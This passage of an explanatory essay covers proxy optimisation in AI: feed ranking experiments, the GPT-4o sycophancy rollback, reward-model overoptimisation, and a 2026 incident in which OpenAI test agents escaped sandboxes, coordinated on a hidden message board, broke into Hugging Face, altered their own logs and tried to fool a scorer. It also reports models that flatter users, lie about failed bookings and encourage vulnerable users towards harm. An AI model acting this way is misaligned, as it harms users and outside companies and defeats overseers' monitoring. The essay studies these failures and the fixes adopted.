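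The penalty has a drawback, because people also change their minds for good reasons and a feed that prevented this would be a poor one. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a rough stand-in for natural change, which they admit will penalise some harmless changes. They also chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to influence users, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. However, the training method was already in use. By 2022 YouTube, Meta and others had used reinforcement learning for recommendations and reported better performance.

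### Whether feeds change what people think

The best-known experiments on real users found almost nothing. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. People spent substantially less time on the platforms, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from an institute at George Washington University. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, so the ranked feed was not worse in every way. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Two companion experiments, which reduced posts from like-minded sources and reshared posts, had no effect on attitudes either, as the political scientist Andy Guess discusses in Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes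 us overblown?*

These results are strong evidence against the idea that ranking keeps shifting each user's opinions, at least over a few months. They are weaker evidence about what ranking did before the experiments began, because most participants had used the ranked feed for years before the researchers switched it off. Milli and colleagues also point out that moving some users to another feed doesn't change what everyone else posts, so the experiments couldn't detect harm from publishers writing angrier material for the whole platform.

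Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, addressed the second gap by testing the effects of switching the ranking both on and off. In the summer of 2023 they assigned 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, these users were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

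Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people began to follow while the ranking was on. It promoted posts by conservative activists, and some users followed them. Afterwards, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. So turning the ranking off doesn't undo its effect, which would also help to explain the null result at Meta. However, the switching-on result rests on only about 1,200 people, all of whom had deliberately chosen a chronological feed, so they may react differently from other users.

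For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to directly reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or support for undemocratic practices, then moved them down for some participants and added more of them for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility among Americans. The confidence intervals only just exclude zero, and nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

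Engagement did not change significantly in either group, though a larger experiment might find a small effect. Facebook saw a similar result with its emoji reactions, which from 2017 counted five times as much as a like. It later set the value of the angry reaction to zero, and engagement did not fall, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog post about the company's internal documents. Platforms may be able to remove some of the most harmful features that hold users' attention without losing much engagement.

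### Side effect or strategy

The new follows on X are a real case of what Krueger and colleagues describe, since a ranking program changed the data it would later receive. But a program can change people without selecting posts for that purpose. The experiment would have had the same result if X's program simply promoted posts that drew replies, and some readers then followed the people who wrote them. To show that a feed changes people because changing them helps it meet its objective, researchers would need to compare a short-horizon program with a long-horizon one on similar users, and check whether the second moves them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues have done this in simulation, but none of the experiments on real feeds did.

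There is more evidence that people at the companies wanted users to form habits. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their platforms, had known the design was dangerous and had failed to warn users (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). The 20-year-old plaintiff had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed features including recommendation algorithms and autoplay for her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%, and another $3 million in punitive damages after finding malice, oppression or fraud (The Free Press Journal, *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal, and in June a judge refused to overturn the verdict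 (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026).

Witnesses suggested that Meta gave priority to young users because they were more likely to stay for a long time, according to The News International's *'Addictive by design'*. The head of Instagram denied that heavy use amounted to addiction and called it "problematic", and Meta argued that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health. The verdict concerned one person, so it does not show what feeds do to the average user. The jury was judging choices that people had made and did not have to decide whether a ranking program had learned on its own to form habits in users. If people chose the habit-forming features, a company can remove them once it decides to or a court makes it, but someone would first have to detect a strategy that a program found in training, which requires measuring how users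 change as well as how much they click.

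## Optimising for praise: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers also train chatbots on proxies, commonly whether people approve of the answers. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw it. Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot tells users what pleases them rather than what is true or good for them.

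OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the updated model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a case that the newsletter item *The User Is Always… a Genius!* takes from Bloomberg, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

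### Why the release went ahead

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for being correct, helpful and safe. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

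Changes that pass tests separately can still fail when combined. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.2 points higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering one 0.15 points higher. With either signal alone, the frank answer still wins by 0.05, but with both it loses by 0.1. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI's posts give no weights. The posts also don't describe an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it remains uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed.

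Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results were generally good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the other results were favourable, and later called that the wrong decision.

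The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. It measured thumbs-up clicks, preferences between answers and usage, and the update had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up clicks. A model that had learned to flatter would probably do well in the trial. The expert testers were judging something else, so they were better placed to notice the problem.

The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions in response to its behaviour, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when user trials look good.

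### How training on human preferences works

The standard method starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score, and in the usual version the gap between two scores determines the predicted choice:

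chance that a person prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the one a person prefers, and an answer that leads by one point has a chance of about 73%. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data are simpler, since a user judges a single answer to their own question.

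Training on human approval can reward poor answers for two reasons. People may choose the worse answer because they can't check the answers or because they like being agreed with. In an early experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. The reward model can also learn the wrong pattern from good choices. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, it may give longer answers higher scores even when they aren't better.

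Researchers disagree about how much people's choices favour sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that people often prefer sycophantic answers to truthful corrections, as summarised in *Sweet Talkers* (2026). *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found a weaker tendency in three public datasets. It measured how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, and subtracted how often it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right.

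Some cases are worrying despite the low averages. When users made a moral or interpersonal claim that called for correction, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users on an open website, and Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is probably the most like ChatGPT's thumbs data, so the low averages offer little reassurance about the signal OpenAI added. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these datasets, so they can't say whether a small preference stays small once training has optimised for it.

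### How far a developer can push a proxy

OpenAI researchers had studied that question more than two years before the update. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements was too expensive. They called its scores the gold standard and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised answers for the smaller models' scores, and measured how the gold score changed.

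The simplest way to optimise is best-of-*n* selection, in which the model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues found that true quality, meaning the gold score relative to its starting level, follows

quality = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from the ones it would originally have given. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the system favours answers that used to be rare. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The number *a* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *b* how strongly further optimisation counts against it. With the illustrative values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the formula gives:

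| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance *d* | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 2.50 |
| about 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

Quality peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) = 5 and returns to its starting level at *d* = 10. The researchers tested up to 60,000 answers, so this peak lies well outside their range. With *a* = 1, *b* would have to be above about 0.16 for the peak to fall within that range. In their experiments, however, the gold score did rise and then fall while the proxy score was still rising.

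Random noise in the score can't explain such a decline, just as a harmless hook left nobody worse off in the model of social media feeds. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on, for which its rules of thumb no longer work. Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the problem. Penalising the model for moving away from its original version worked no better than stopping training early.

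For reinforcement learning they found a different curve, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), with its own values of *a* and *b*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that this curve also fits newer methods that have no separate reward model, so doing without the reward model does not remove the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also takes the amount of data into account, and concludes that achievable performance grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When data are the limit, a developer has to square the number of comparisons to make use of twice the divergence.

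This only partly explains the GPT-4o case. The law describes how a reward model departs from the judges it imitates, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any gap between what judges choose and what people really want. If the judges enjoy flattery, flattery raises the gold score too. The people in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the update, so at least part of the problem probably came from this second gap, which a better reward model would not close.

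### Finding the users who reward bad answers

A few months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what a model learns when developers train it directly on users' reactions. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

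In one setting, simulated users asked for help with a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error. They tended to give a thumbs-down when told about the error, and they couldn't see what the tool had reported. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. The chatbot learned to encourage them to give in. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

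Most real users would not reward such replies, so the researchers reduced the share of therapy users who did to 2%. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to tell them apart from the rest, encouraging harmful behaviour in them and responding properly to everyone else. If it had encouraged harm in all users, it would have lost far more approval from the 98% than it gained from the 2%.

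This also makes the problem hard to detect. After training with the 2%, the model did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers tried adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but this made detection even harder because it improved the therapy chatbot's test scores while reducing its harmful behaviour only slightly. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to catch.

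When the researchers let the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. This resembles the biased reasoning that Anthropic later described in Mythos 5. However, Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The experiments had no real users, which is an obvious weakness. The researchers also picked settings where they expected trouble, and they call the feedback in one of them unrealistic. But their conclusion requires only that a small group of people approve of bad answers and reveal something about themselves as they type, and both assumptions seem safe. We don't know how strong the effect would be in a commercial system, where many other rewards would work against it.

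### What sycophancy does to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in March 2026 and is the largest study of the effects. They gave 11 models requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour, and reported that the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one poster who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up.

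The 51% compares with zero human support because the researchers chose only posts that the community had condemned, and Reddit's voters may be harsher than most people. But siding with half of those posters is a lot, even if the voters were sometimes wrong.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Some got a version that affirmed users about as often as leading commercial models do, and others got one that did not. People who talked to the affirming version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger, up to 62% and 28%, when participants read a single reply about an imaginary conflict. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the affirming replies about 9% higher in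 quality, trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again.

People made these statements straight afterwards, and the researchers did not follow up to see who apologised. Willingness to use a chatbot again is also weak evidence of the dependence in the title. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) has more direct accounts from ChatGPT users, some of whom describe relying emotionally on its validation and compare this to addiction. Many others just found the flattery annoying. These accounts can't show how common dependence is.

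Sycophancy also affects people's opinions and their view of themselves. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people, after talking to agreeable models, held more extreme attitudes, were more certain of them, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic.

As one of its remedies, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should discourage flattery that people tire of. But as with feeds, optimising for the long term also rewards whatever brings people back, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more inclined to return to the model that had impaired their judgement.

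### Whether approval is evidence of value

People who ask for advice often want support as well, and a chatbot that contradicted everyone would be useless. Approval is also some evidence of quality. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimising for the proxy improved quality at first and reduced it only later. Someone could reasonably ask why a developer should overrule what hundreds of millions of adults say they like.

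In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone of the replies and whether they endorsed the person's behaviour. A warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference to how far people felt in the right or how willing they were to make amends, but endorsement did. A chatbot could therefore in principle be kind and still disagree, though it may be harder to train one that way. Ibrahim and colleagues, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

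Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, provide some support for the objection. They gave about 400 people one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Users rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and were less satisfied with it than with any of the others. Yet sycophancy did no measurable harm to the results on these tasks, since people changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions and the final emails were equally good.

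The same finding undermines approval as a measure of quality, because the ratings differed clearly while the quality of the emails did not. The tasks were also easy. The instructions changed both the tone and how much the model agreed with users, so users may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its disagreement.

A thumbs-up also records only one person's reaction at one moment. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel, the friend who is owed an apology can't rate the answer. That is reason enough to treat approval as one signal among several and to check it against outcomes that users don't rate.

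### How current models score

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each containing a claim whose validity they had labelled in advance. They measured how often each model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. That fits Anthropic's description of its models in December 2025 as "the least sycophantic of any to date" (quoted in Associated Press, 2026). The 14 models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

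Models were most likely to agree too readily with the people who most needed an honest answer, those who seemed closed to disagreement. The average rate was 34.2% for these users and 14.0% for users who seemed open to disagreement. Placing a short profile of the user, of the kind many chatbots now keep, just before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles in the test were synthetic, so the size of the effect in daily use may differ. *SyPS* (2026) also warns that tests with neutrally worded questions may understate sycophancy, since real users often express confidence or distress.

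Instructions can reduce sycophancy. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the default GPT-5.4-mini ended up with the right one 59.6% of the time, and the version told to put accuracy first did so 81.9% of the time. Their general knowledge was about the same. Training a model to resist mistaken users could also make it slower to accept corrections from users who are right, according to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which treats deference to users as one case of a model revising its answers in light of new information. When a prompt also contained a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source, models followed the source more often than the user.

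## Acting unsupervised: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A chatbot's user can see its flattery while reading its answers, but often nobody reviews what an agent does until much later. At OpenAI in July 2026, that delay lasted 11 days. Agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep their actions from affecting anything outside it. They contacted one another and broke into Hugging Face.

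Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report from OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examined what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

### Notes in a shared store

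OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, but many fetched software from the same internal package store. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent needed linked documents to complete a spreadsheet but could not open them without internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution, tried and failed to reach the internet through the store, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing database file, reasoned that some other agent might have it and left a note in the store asking for it. From 13 May, more agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some had reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes.

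In late June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks gives a model a program with a known weakness, which the model has to exploit to retrieve a flag. The agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the security hole it had found and built a new copy, which also erased the messages. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

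By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board. OpenAI says it trained the model behind most of these agents during the weeks the first board existed. In one of the training runs that contributed to this model, serious cases of unauthorised sharing between agents had risen sharply. Rebuilding the store deleted the messages but did not undo anything the model had learned from using them.

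### Five days in July

The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate. The other agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of similar size.

The main message board began late on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On the morning of 9 July, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder, but OpenAI had allowed the new agent to do much more work. It took over the founder's notes and began to direct the others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about a tenth of all assignments while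 it was active.

On 10 July an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning an agent extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%, and roughly 700 joined in all. That afternoon they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised process to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or a related test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

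At about 01:30 on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended these agents' runs, but do not know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. At the end of the month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed four other public services, as reported in Abdullahi (2026), *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*.

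### A check that did not exist

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the program. Submitting the flag would have earned a pass. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also inspect the record of each run to check that the agent had used the intended weakness. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never implemented this check, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its scorer did not look at how an agent had found the flag. The agents spent days trying to satisfy or deceive a check that did not exist, and broke into another company in the process, without improving their scores.

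The agents were attempting reward hacking, or scoring well by unintended means. In an old example from OpenAI, an agent playing a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race. Unlike the CoinRun agent's mistake, reward hacking raises the score, so training reinforces it.

OpenAI found that this had happened to models involved in the attack. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time. The site did not allow this, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly. In one of the internal model's training runs, the model probed the surrounding systems in this way more often as training went on. OpenAI adds that an unexpected shortcut is sometimes what a developer wants, which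 makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

An evaluation normally measures a model without training it, so passing in July would not have earned the agents any reward in this technical sense. They tried to pass anyway, as one would expect if training had taught them to seek passing scores. However, a rise in similar behaviour during training does not prove that training caused this attack.

The first press reports described a simpler motive. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that the models had hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, and OpenAI still lists the search for solutions online as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the scorer. They had an AI model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records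 of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and the solutions and records were for about 30%. The researchers did not check this sorting carefully, and the categories overlap, since another agent's record might reveal both the answer and how the scorer worked.

Their explanation still fits the facts better. The agents already had their flags, and many were sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. The difference matters for safety because an agent that wants the answers can stop once it finds them, while an agent that wants to be sure of deceiving an unknown examiner can always find a reason to look for more information, and to seek more access to get it.

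Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions because of the same imagined check. At least a fifth showed clear interest in this, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small successful alterations, all of which looked like tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its scorers or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with those alterations unless the two statements refer to different logs. Both investigations found that the agents wrote mostly about deceiving the automated scorer and very little about deceiving people. This is only mildly reassuring, because a record altered for a scorer would also mislead a person who read it.

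### Impossible tasks and persistence

Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

More tasks may have been broken than the number left unsolved suggests. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs, or at least 269, cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. If that is right, models have passed at least 71 tasks that had no legitimate solution. A scorer that checks only the flag would allow this, so the test may have overstated the models' abilities as well as provoking them.

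Agents with more room to think were also more likely to find and use the board, partly because an agent that works for days can try more things. But OpenAI also found that agents rarely gave up, and often turned to methods further outside the rules as a task went on. Their training had encouraged persistence because a model that quits early is of little use on hard problems, but persistence is dangerous when the only options left are bad ones.

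Most agents never got this far. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, no more than about 6% used the board. But low rates offer little protection at that scale. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one of 30,000 agents does so is 95%. Only one agent has to start a board, because the others can use it once they find it.

### Why agents joined an attack they called out of scope

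The agents' written reasoning, or chain of thought, shows that many recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task, and some also questioned whether it was ethical. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent concluding that the attack was an intended part of the test. In the Claude incidents, by contrast, most of the models took real systems for part of the exercise.

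The message board influenced agents partly because they treated each other's posts as permission. In one case OpenAI described, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued, though no person had authorised it. OpenAI had trained its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool, and believes this habit carried over to the unofficial board.

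Other agents also had login details, files and the results of experiments, which would help with almost any task. The thesis of instrumental convergence would predict an interest in such resources. Of the 100 agents whose motives the AI model sorted, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details. Only 21 mentioned helping or strengthening the group. Even so, agents often shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that agents tried to benefit from others' work without contributing.

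Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group learn how the scorer or the test machines behaved, which required experiments that could permanently end a run. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left, pressing them to volunteer. One volunteer announced an experiment and never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it. Another promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours and gave in after a recruiter told it the result would "save hundreds".

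The volunteers often had little to lose. Many believed that they had already spoiled their chances of passing, because the flag appeared in their records before they had found it in the intended way. If such an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and an experiment has a 2% chance of finding a method that would let 200 others pass, then volunteering loses the agent 0.01 expected passes and gains the group four. An agent that gives any real weight to the others' success should volunteer. Agents did not always do so. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Another had a very large budget left and worried that stopping early was not worth it, but other agents persuaded it to go ahead.

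The agents often cooperated poorly. Agents ignored requests to pause, interfered with one another's work and once accidentally posted under the wrong name. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. The group had rules about who owned a piece of work and who could veto a plan, but none that prohibited attacking a company.

A few agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. These cases show the models could recognise limits and sometimes keep to them. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none tried. Some reasoned that it was not their job, and others saw no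 way to do it and did not look for one. OpenAI could have provided a simple way to report problems, though nothing in the transcripts suggests that many agents would have used it.

### The missed chances to stop them

OpenAI had its first chance to act in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how this happened. The failure was serious because training continued, and the models being trained included the one that would lead the attack.

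On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI's report gives no reason. One possible reason is that an agent attacking computers during a hacking test can look as if it is doing its job. Agents had taken administrator control of the store the day before the alert, and they entered Hugging Face two weeks after it.

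The outage of 4 July gave OpenAI a third chance. Responders found and removed unauthorised administrator accounts, then closed the hole that had allowed them. They treated the outage as a software fault, and tests resumed within two days. The repair was necessary, but it did not address the agents that had gone looking for the hole, and they soon found another. Responders had described the message board in June, but the people deciding whether to restart the tests did not have this crucial information.

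During the attack, OpenAI had a monitoring system that might have caught it, in which models read other models' chains of thought and flagged misbehaviour. The system covered many of the company's training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a generous test, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. The estimate is still plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about cheating.

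Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July did not reveal the connection either. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems led to the discovery. Responders began to shut down the runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37, and by then agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster.

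### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says that an agent facing a broken or impossible task should ask for clarification or stop. It is making more use of automated graders that reward this and that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from its own incidents. It is difficult to reward stopping without also teaching models to abandon tasks that are merely hard, and 198 unsolved tasks show that developers can't always tell whether a task is hard or is broken or impossible.

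OpenAI does not regard communication between agents as a problem in itself, because it trains and sells systems that depend on such communication. It is building training tasks that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. These tasks address the behaviour of the agent that treated "GO" as permission, but not that of the agents that joined because the board had information they were looking for.

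OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff are on call at all hours for the most severe alerts, and must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also isolating sandboxes more strictly, so that a single flaw in a shared service should no longer give a model access to the internet.

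On 25 July OpenAI also paused all training and use of the internal model and models derived from it. In August it paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and at the end of that month its largest planned training run was still on hold. The pauses gave staff time to strengthen the research systems, but OpenAI describes their cost as significant.

According to the complaint in a Californian lawsuit, summarised by IBTimes UK, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If the complaint is accurate, detection had improved a great deal since July, but OpenAI still missed the 30-minute response limit it had announced less than a month earlier. OpenAI paused training of its latest models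 again later in September, the Associated Press reported.

### What the outside investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts. To check how much was missing, they traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. That is unusually good access for outsiders, and it supports their account of what happened between 7 and 13 July.

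The agreed scope left out most of what would explain the attack or predict another. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards and its response were also out of scope. The investigators could not run the internal model themselves, so they could not change one condition and see what happened, as Anthropic did when it reran Mythos 5.

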